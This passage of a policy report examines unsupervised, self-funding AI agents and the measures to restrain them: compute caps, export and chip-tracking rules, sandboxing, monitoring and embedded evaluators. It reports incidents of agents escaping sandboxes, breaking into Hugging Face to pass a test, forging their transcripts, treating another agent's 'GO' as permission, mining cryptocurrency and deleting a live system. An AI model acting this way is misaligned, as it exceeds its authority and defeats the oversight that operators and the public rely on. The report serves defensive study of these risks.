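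The economic barrier is finding work that pays more than it costs to do. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects, on which the best agent produced acceptable work only 2.5% of the time. That figure is badly out of date, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. However, the index gives each agent a project, while a self-funding agent also has to find a client, win their trust and collect the money.

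Other barriers are legal or contractual. An agent has no legal identity, so it struggles to open a bank account, and many websites ban automated accounts or require proof of identity. An agent that writes under the name samiopenlife reported spending $2,370 and earning $50 in 79 days, after several platforms suspended or restricted it. Cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid banks, but it doesn't help with freelance websites that require a passport.

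### Who answers for the agent

Courts don't treat software as a legal person, so responsibility normally falls on its developer or operator. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed in 2025 against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. For an automaton, the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever started it, but a victim may not be able to identify that person if the hosting service never did. The connection between that person and the agent's actions weakens further once the agent has changed its code and started other agents.

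One proposal is to give such agents a limited legal status, like a company's, so that courts could fine them and require them to carry insurance. That status could let the people behind an agent blame it for harm they caused. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer powers to freeze or seize the agent's money, combined with continued liability for anyone who helps deploy the agent or profits from it.

### The case for building them, and Buterin's reply

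Some builders want agents that pay their own bills, since running an agent around the clock is expensive. Others hope to take a share of the profits. Wen also argues that it is safer to develop autonomous agents in the open, where people can watch how they evolve, than in private. Wei Dai, of the investment firm 1kx, thinks telling people what not to build is futile and would rather shape the platforms the agents run on. Nader Dabit, a software developer who works on cryptocurrency, argues that the industry needs more strange experiments, including ones that fail.

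Openness helps somewhat, because researchers can inspect Automaton's code and find its weaknesses, but published code doesn't reveal what thousands of separate copies are doing. Wen said that agents with profitable strategies keep them secret, as human traders do, and those are the agents that outsiders most need to understand. Publishing the software also gives it to people who don't care about safety. Bankless suggests testing such agents in controlled settings, which would preserve much of the scientific value with less risk.

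Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied to Wen, "Bro, this is wrong", in a post quoted in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. His main objection is that these agents increase the "feedback distance" between people and AI, meaning that people see and correct an agent's actions later and less often. He thinks this produces worthless content for now, but with much more powerful AI it would raise the risk of irreversible harm to humanity. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) adds his point that an agent that relies on models from OpenAI or Anthropic is hardly sovereign, even if it has its own wallet.

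Events at iLands later supported the first part of this criticism. Koebler (2026) reported in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that Jeff Sebo, an academic who studies AI consciousness, had received about 40 emails from the platform's agents in a week, most of them seeking money. Tang apologised and said a review had found no company instruction or human coordination behind the emails. Each message was polite and fairly harmless, but together they were a nuisance that no single owner had chosen to create.

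### People who attack with agents

Deliberate attacks have also increased. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Developers can still see requests made through resold access, unlike those made to a downloaded model, but may not know who is making them.

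Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, at least seven times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) suggests that many of the breaches involved AI. Attacks may have increased less than reports, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to report a breach. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

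The British agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. However, many organisations don't follow such practice, and an attacker whose attempts cost almost nothing can keep trying until one of them misses an update.

Careful companies could not prevent these attacks, which supports the argument that the worst operators matter most when many people can run agents. The attacks don't show a loss of control, because people chose to carry them out and could presumably stop.

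### Dependence on suppliers and owners

Self-funding agents also remain more controllable than their makers suggest. After Koebler asked iLands for comment in December, Tang restarted agents that had run out of money, even though they belonged to the platform's users. A company that can restart an agent without its owner's involvement can presumably stop it too. The servers that Dogariu and Pouwelse designed check a shared code library every minute and install whatever code they find there, so anyone in charge of the library can control all of them.

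The low earnings of today's agents are therefore reassuring only about agents that must support themselves through honest work on someone else's platform. They offer no reassurance about open-weight models whose operators pay for the hardware.

Crime might make it easier for an agent to cover its costs. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent rewarded for revenue could discover that illegal work pays better, even if its developer never intended this. If an agent costs 23 cents a day to run, one successful fraud could fund it for years. There is no well-documented case of an agent funding itself this way, but the attackers of autumn 2026 showed that cheap models are already useful to criminals.

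## Measures that track and limit computing power

An unsupervised agent still needs chips, which are much easier to count than copies of a model's weights. Somebody who holds the weights can send a copy abroad within hours, while a chip costs tens of thousands of dollars and can be in only one place. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Aguirre argues that governments could verify and enforce limits on computing power through this supply chain because so few companies control it. Large sites are also hard to hide because they use hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

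Governments and campaigners designed most existing measures for other purposes, such as stopping hackers from renting American servers, keeping advanced chips out of China, or preventing anyone from building a superintelligence. How far these measures would restrain an unsupervised agent depends especially on who counts as a customer and how large an installation must be before a rule applies.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

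The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies in January 2024 (BIS, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests*, 2024). The rule would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records (Baker Botts, *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*). They would also have had to tell the government when a foreigner used their hardware to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

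The proposal relied on two presidential orders, one from 2021 on cyberattacks and one from 2023 on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed. The United States therefore seems to have no general rule requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

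Such a rule would be an obstacle for self-funding agents, which have no identity documents. It might change businesses like Conway Cloud, a hosting service that rents servers to automatons without asking for proof of identity. But an agent with a cooperative owner could use the owner's identity. The 2024 proposal also did not cover American customers, foreign cloud companies that don't resell American services, or anyone who owns chips. A front company might also pass the check, since a registered name and an office can reveal little about who will use the chips.

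### Reporting large training runs

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that training a general-purpose model has taken, or will take, more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The law presumes that a model trained with this much computation poses a "systemic risk", so its developer must also assess and reduce the dangers and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The 2023 US executive order set a similar notification duty at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but that duty lapsed when Trump revoked the order.

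A common rule of thumb for the size of a training run is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens in the training data

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The model uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so its training took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of the European threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and would cross the threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens, so K3 and its successor K3.1 Pro probably crossed it.

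Notifying officials of a training run can alert them to a strong model before the public can download it. The notification doesn't show where copies go afterwards, and someone who only runs a downloaded model has no training run to report.

### Export controls and remote access

For a long time, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not legally import, as Megaspeed's customers did. BIS (2026) issued a rule in November to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the government is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

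Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US export rule on remote access to GPUs. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to anyone who later resells the chips or changes their use. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, to keep serving them.

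"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

Data centres that work as one system count together. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. The government sees a risk of smuggling in these five countries.

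The US government has been less willing to control chip exports worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, would have required worldwide licensing of chip exports and covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November rule formally abolished most of it. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required government approval for chip exports worldwide, according to PYMNTS's *US Pulls Back Draft Regulation Targeting Global AI Chip Shipments* (2026).

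Congress may tighten chip restrictions on China. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a set of chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican published the text of the annual defence bill, which included chip measures. According to a former White House official quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026), the bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

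These rules depend on where a company is based, regardless of what it does with the chips. A fraud ring in a country that the United States trusts could rent a thousand chips without triggering the remote-access rule. Even a Chinese company could rent up to 760 H100s, enough to hold 31 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. The rules help with supervising agents mainly in an indirect way, because more data centres now have a legal reason to find out who their largest customers really are.

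### Checking where chips are

Export controls work only if somebody can tell when a chip has moved. A chip can help by answering a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each one has to go there and back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

100 × *t* kilometres away

A reply that reaches Singapore in 5 milliseconds must come from within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another machine can't easily answer in its place. The owner could delay the reply, which would make the chip look farther away than it is, but could not make the reply arrive sooner.

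The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require checks on the location of chips, but not necessarily by a particular method. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of the building, statements from the company, or signals from the chip when it comes online. The defence bill published in December includes requirements to track chips, so some form of tracking could soon become law.

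The industry's public and private positions seem to differ. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that they could of course do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation. But in December 2025 Nvidia announced a tool that would let customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip was in, so at least part of the technology exists.

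The wording of a chip security law matters as much as the technology. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the version a House committee passed in March allows "periodic" inspections, which an owner could prepare for by moving chips before the inspectors arrive. Nuclear inspectors can turn up at short notice to prevent this kind of preparation. The bill also gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the first requirements, a long time in a field where the best open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months.

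The same text covers chips exported to a foreign country or transferred within one, so it would not apply to an operator inside the United States. Location checks also would not show what a chip was doing. Twenty-four chips kept where their owner said they would be would pass every check, even if they were running agents that nobody monitored. The checks would mainly help against the black market, by leaving fewer untraceable chips for anyone who wants to stay hidden.

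### Chips that report what they are running

An inspector could check what a chip is doing through a process called attestation. The chip produces a statement about the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that the chip's owner can't read. A remote computer then compares the statement with a list of approved programs. Some AI chips can already do this to assure cloud customers that nobody has tampered with their work. For oversight, the statement would go to a regulator instead.

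Aguirre's *Compute accounting technical details* proposes a way to stop chips remotely. Any group of chips with fast connections and a combined speed above 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission to keep running. A remote "governor" would receive data about the chips' activity and grant or withhold this permission, and the chips would stop if it did not arrive. A government could then shut down a misbehaving cluster without first locating it, which would remove much of the danger of unmonitored compute.

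No law required either form of control in December 2026. Foster plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence. A remote system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. Even if the bill passed, it would be hard to apply to the millions of chips already in use. Aguirre thinks software updates could add many of the requirements to existing chips, but that robust versions would need new designs. Owners would also have little reason to install an update that let somebody else turn their chips off.

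Even accurate attestation of which model a chip has loaded would give a regulator little information about how the model is being used, because the same weights can repair a hospital's software or break into it. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, supports much stricter controls but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish harmless from dangerous uses of AI. A remote off switch would also be a tempting target, because anyone who took control of it could stop many businesses at once.

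### Caps, a treaty and a ban

Some proposals would prohibit the largest uses of computing power. Aguirre suggests a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second for running one. The US government would begin by asking companies to stop any new training run that might exceed the limit, and within about a year would require them to register runs above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It would then negotiate an agreement with China and other countries that make advanced chips. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance, and countries in the agreement would restrict sales of the best hardware to those that did not join.

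Distillation would not get a developer under the cap, because Aguirre counts the work of training the teacher model towards the student's total.

The cap on running AI is very high for restraining unsupervised agents. It equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed, which would allow a million copies of a human-level worker by Karnofsky's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each. Kimi K3.1 Pro can run on 24 H100s, about one four-thousandth of the cap. The cap makes more sense for Aguirre's purpose, which was to stop systems from becoming far more capable and much faster than people.

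Other parts of the plan apply to smaller systems. A system that combined strong autonomy, broad skills and expert-level intelligence would need approval before training, and a safety case and an off switch that nobody could remove before release. Its developer and operator would be liable for any harm, even if they had been careful. In principle, these rules cover an agent running on three servers, but a regulator would first have to learn that the agent existed, and liability deters only people who expect to be identified.

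The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods, proposes much lower limits. Its draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to delay superintelligence for as long as safety work requires, possibly decades. MIRI accepts that no government will adopt the treaty immediately. A predecessor, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), set one threshold above which development would stop and another above which states would regulate it.

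MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's current limits:

| Activity | Limit | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Above 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Prohibition |
| Any training | Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Prohibition |
| Owning a cluster | Above 16 H100-equivalents | The treaty's controls apply |

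Member states would move larger clusters into a small number of declared data centres, where inspectors could check that the clusters were used only for permitted work. MIRI calculates that the largest unmonitored cluster would have cost about $500,000 in 2025. Moonshot's training of Kimi K2 would have been illegal under these rules because it used about three times the maximum amount of computation.

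In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. As the article's title suggests, critics think the listed traits describe existing systems. If they are right, the bill might apply to people who run such systems as well as those who build them, but enforcing it would still require a way to find them.

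### Could an operator under the treaty's limit run a leading model?

MIRI's limit on clusters is the strictest of these thresholds, so it offers the best chance of catching a small operator. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1,400 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Sixteen H100s have

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB

of memory, so the model does not quite fit. But H100-equivalents count speed, not memory. Nvidia's H200 is as fast as an H100 and has 141 GB. The newer B300 has 288 GB and is about two and a half times as fast, so six of them count as 15 H100-equivalents.

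| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Memory | Room for Kimi K3.1 Pro? | Agents at once, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No, 120 GB short | None |
| 16 H200s | 16 | 2,256 GB | Yes, with 856 GB to spare | About 320 |
| 6 B300s | About 15 | 1,728 GB | Yes, with 328 GB to spare | About 120 |

As before, the agent counts are based on 2.7 GB of memory per agent, and the true counts would be lower. Still, an operator could run the leading open-weight model of late 2026 while staying within the limits of the strictest serious proposal.

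The same limit is very effective at restricting training. Suppose 16 H100s each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and spend 40% of their time on useful work, for a total of 6.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second. They would reach the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10<sup>22</sup> operations in 18 days and its maximum of 10<sup>24</sup> in five years. A leading training run of 2025, at roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, would take them about 2,500 years.

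Limiting the size of a cluster makes training impractically slow because training is a single enormous job, but it constrains running a model less because that work is a series of small jobs. If K3.1 Pro works like K3, producing a million tokens, enough to do an hour of a skilled person's work, takes about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations, less than a billionth of the number used in the leading training run. The operator only needs enough memory to hold the weights, and additional chips allow more agents to run.

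If the treaty's training limit came early enough, it would stop developers from making such models, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. Letting small operators run K3.1 Pro is not a failure by the treaty's own standards, because the treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, not to police every small cluster. The cluster limit could still keep each unmonitored site to a few hundred agents. An operator who wanted 10,000 agents would need more than 30 sites, even with H200s, and each additional site would make it more likely that somebody notices.

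### Objections and replies

Privacy is a concern because people use computers for confidential work. A hospital may run a model on patients' records, and a journalist may use one to search leaked documents. Customer checks collect identities but needn't reveal what anyone computes, and a location check reveals only where a chip is. Attestation is more intrusive, though a chip could confirm that it was running an approved program without disclosing the data. These protections would not reassure someone whose government decides which programs to approve. MIRI tries to leave private individuals alone. An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so few households would come near the limit of 16 H100s.

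These limits are more likely to affect researchers and small companies. A university group with a few servers could exceed 16 H100-equivalents, and even a permitted cluster would reach the monitoring threshold for training in under three weeks. A limit of 64 chips would burden these groups less, but a cluster of that size could reach the prohibited total of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 15 months. Monitored training would still be allowed, and most academic projects are far too small to require monitoring.

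Much of the expense of checking customers is the same for cloud companies of any size. If the staff and software cost $200,000 a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $10 million in sales and a negligible share for Amazon. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) addresses the American proposal on behalf of members that are mostly small and medium-sized businesses. A government could reduce the burden by requiring checks only for customers who rent a server full of AI chips. This would exempt most web hosts, but an agent could avoid the check by renting one chip at a time.

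Opponents also fear that controls on compute would concentrate power. A government that can refuse a licence or switch off a cluster could use these powers against its critics, and declared data centres would put most of the world's best chips in a few hands. Aguirre replies that power is already concentrating, and that an unrestricted race would leave much of the economy to AI systems run by a handful of giant companies. The caps would bind those companies most. This is a good answer to the complaint that caps favour big business, but a weaker one to the fear of government abuse. That fear is much more serious for a remote off switch than for a duty to report training runs, and a government can adopt either without the other.

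The most practical difficulty is evasion through other countries. Each time the United States has tightened its rules, some buyers have found another route, which is partly why the November rule named five more countries. A treaty would have the same problem with states that refused to join, which could attract researchers and companies wanting to escape the limits. A member might also secretly sponsor work there. The main reply is that these states would still need chips and would struggle to make their own. The defence bill includes a measure that would press American allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. That reply is strongest for big projects and weaker for those that need fewer chips, because a smuggler can supply 16 chips to almost any country.

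Fixed thresholds become less effective as AI training becomes more efficient. If the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability fell to a third each year, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three years, which is below the European threshold for notification. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the limits to compensate, and the European Commission can already adjust its threshold. MIRI would also restrict some AI research, partly to slow these efficiency gains.

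Regulators have less room to adjust limits on the computing power used to run models. A limit low enough to cover Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment, would put ordinary gaming computers under supervision.

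## Measures that limit, watch and stop agents

Chip controls don't stop an operator who has only a few servers, so safety also depends heavily on how people run and monitor agents. A willing operator can limit an agent before it starts and monitor it while it works. If the operator can't or won't stop the agent, someone else has to find it and cut it off.

### Limits before a run

Isolation keeps an agent away from everything its task doesn't require, including the internet, the company's internal network and other agents. In 2026 it failed in Irregular's tests because of a configuration mistake, and at OpenAI through a shared package service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company had tested its sandboxes, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the service. Operators planning a sandbox therefore need to consider what an agent could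 reach if it took over any service it can use.

If an agent needs some internet access, its operator can permit a short list of network addresses and block the rest. AISI's agents had open access in July, and a list limited to the simulated network would probably have kept them away from real people's projects. But if an approved service can fetch material from anywhere, the agent may be able to do the same through it.

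Credentials are the passwords and keys that let a program use an account. A narrow credential works for one system and one purpose, and expires soon. METR's audit found that employees of AI companies often let agents use the employees' full permissions instead. The operator also can't narrow credentials that belong to other people. OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed on the public internet, and all 14 allowed changes to files.

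Operators can cap the money or computing power an agent uses. OpenAI found that agents that did very large amounts of reasoning drove the July incident, so lower caps might have reduced the damage. However, the agents pooled work from separate runs, so operators also need to cap the group's total use as well as each agent's.

The software around a model can pause before the riskiest steps until a person approves them. Reid and colleagues call these pauses approval checkpoints. They make most sense for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, sending money or publishing code. *Signals in the Noise* describes a case from December 2025 in which a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine bug fix, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage. Requiring approval before the deletion might have prevented the outage.

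Approval also has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because nobody had authorised it to run code on the company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission.

### Records, alerts and identities

An activity record shows what an agent did, which systems it contacted and, where available, its chain of thought. The record helps only if somebody reads it. Anthropic had complete transcripts of its break-ins for months before it looked for the break-ins. Agents must also be prevented from changing the record, since OpenAI's agents forged parts of their transcripts. Records made outside the agent's machine, such as those from the firewall that exposed ROME's mining, are harder for the agent to falsify.

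People can't read millions of pages of logs, so companies use other AI models as monitors. Before July, OpenAI used such monitors on many large training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests that led to the attack. Its later experiments suggest that the monitors would have worked on those tests.

An alert also needs to reach a person who can stop the run. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff followed an alert to the agents' message board and saw no need to stop the test.

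Companies can also watch for unexplained use of chips. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) recommended that developers be able to detect agents that start unauthorised training runs or use large amounts of computing power for their own research. It said developers should then restrict those agents' access and, if necessary, shut them down. The recommendations came from a workshop with 20 participants, who also wanted companies to tell their governments quickly about potentially catastrophic risks. Clymer and colleagues warned in April 2025 that most such safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a company that started then would still have been working on them in December 2026.

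An agent identity is a credential that lets other systems trace an agent to an accountable operator, much as a number plate connects a car to its owner. Such a credential could have helped Hugging Face trace the agents behind its July incident to OpenAI. Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But an agent that breaks in with somebody else's password has no reason to present a credential of its own.

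Agent identities are more useful against everyday carelessness, such as the unwanted emails from iLands agents. Websites could refuse automated visitors that don't identify themselves, but some agents would then pose as people. Proving that every visitor is human would require ordinary users to give up some privacy. Agent identity also has no settled standard, and Reid and colleagues list it among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to fill.

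### What OpenAI changed after July

In August 2026 OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and tighter control over access to model weights. It also redesigned its network so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet, and began using its own models to test these barriers with simulated attacks.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or evaluation. For its stronger Astra models, the rule covers all work with tools. The most severe alerts summon staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 19 July alert had counted as severe, this rule would have stopped the agents about five hours sooner than staff did. OpenAI wants severe alerts to eventually shut agents down automatically.

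The company now also rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. It is building training exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from agents without authority.

These remedies fit what went wrong, although OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different.

### Outside assessors

AI companies used to let outsiders test a model mainly when it was finished and close to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of the attack was never intended for release. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. The argument is sound, though Apollo Research sells this kind of expertise.

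Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see this material and publish their conclusions. They should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto those conclusions, although it can require redactions.

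The redactions can be extensive. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely state its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the rest.

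There is some evidence that this trust is reasonable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but said publicly that the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. In November it signed agreements with four organisations:

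| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks on site |
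| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms for each group. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for METR and Goodfire in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

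In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access", but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that they can't read the company's internal chat. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, told NPR that such conversations are how evaluators discover their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

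The publication terms are more generous. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or independent evidence supports it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research may disclose the refusal, so it could warn the public that something was missing even when it could not reveal what.

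METR has also asked companies to keep systematic records of misbehaviour and let independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst cases. The investigators would establish what an agent did, what in its training caused it, and whether the planned fix would remove that cause. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They might also retrain a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, longer than the six days outsiders spent at OpenAI.

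### Amodei's outline for a law

All these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that Congress make several of them compulsory for leading AI developers. The outline has five parts:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
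- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- A "speed limit" would delay the use of a much stronger model to build its successor.
- The government could control the pace of development more broadly, including by blocking risky training.

Amodei opposes a general pause. He thinks a pause is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that developers can build it safely if they go slowly enough.

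Anthropic has begun to follow the outline, but less strictly than Amodei wants the law to be. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve the next one, while the law would require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that waited 90 days while its rivals waited 14 might soon fall behind, which is a good reason for a common rule.

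*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to their own advantage. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton expects this to improve the prospects for AI legislation, though the White House may still resist it (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026).

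Such a law would help with unsupervised agents mainly because an evaluator might find a dangerous ability before a developer published a model's weights. It would do little about someone who had already downloaded them.

### Finding an agent that nobody supervises

*Signals in the Noise* identifies 12 kinds of trace that could help outsiders detect an uncontrolled agent, and rates how easy each would be to collect and how much it would reveal. It draws on existing research and interviews with 14 specialists.

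Two kinds of traces score highly on both counts. The first is conversations that users publish after an AI system deceives or defies them. A monitoring project at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, has collected hundreds of real incidents this way. The second is effort out of proportion to its purpose, where an agent does far more than its task requires or uses the skills of a government hacking team for something trivial. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, hundreds of agents broke into a company to pass a test.

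Constant activity is a weaker clue, because ordinary software also runs all night. Unexpected copying between computers would be very revealing, but outsiders can rarely see it. Regulators with access to companies' data could detect it much more easily.

The specialists had the most confidence in watching network traffic to the companies that run leading models. When an agent rents a model, each step of its reasoning passes through one of a few large providers. Monitoring this traffic would work well for agents like Automaton, which rent their models, but an agent that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its operator's own three servers sends none. *Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that outsiders can see less as agents move to private hardware, and that nobody has tested its methods on a confirmed loss of control.

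False alarms would be a problem too. Suppose a million customers each run one agent and ten of those agents are out of control. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would produce nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At an hour per alert, one person would need about 25 weeks to check them all. A large cloud company could afford that, but automatically cutting off every flagged customer would be unwise.

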